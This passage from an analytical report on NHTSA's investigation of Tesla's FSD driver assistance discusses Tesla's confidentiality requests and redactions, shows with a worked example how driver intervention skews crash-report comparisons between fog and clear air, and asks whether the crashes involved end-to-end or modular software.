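Much of what Tesla has told the agency is secret. Tesla argues in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that competitors could use its answers to improve their own vehicles and methods of investigation. In December 2025 it requested confidential treatment for data on 22 reported incidents, and in March 2026 for data on eight more. Public crash reports also have gaps. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in which a Tesla was standing still in a live traffic lane with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons in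 both cases.

The supervising driver also distorts the comparison between good and bad visibility. A crash usually happens only when both the system and the driver miss a hazard, and fog makes it harder for both to see. Suppose FSD fails to brake 10,000 times each in clear air and in fog. If the driver fails to step in once in 10,000 cases in clear air and once in 1,000 in fog, there will be one crash in clear air and ten in fog. Judged by crash reports, FSD would appear much worse in fog, although it failed equally often in both. The reports would also omit nearly all of its failures, because the driver prevented the crash.

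Finally, the cars may not have been running an end-to-end network. Tesla introduced end-to-end driving in cities with version 12, which reached most customers in early 2024, and on motorways some months later. Earlier versions had a modular stack, with planning code written by programmers. The fatal crash in November 2023 therefore almost certainly involved the older design. The other three crashes on the original list happened before mid-October 2024 and could have involved either design.

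In November 2024 and again in July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the software version involved in each crash, but it has not published the versions. The six newer incidents are more likely to have involved an end-to-end network, and the version numbers would show whether they did.
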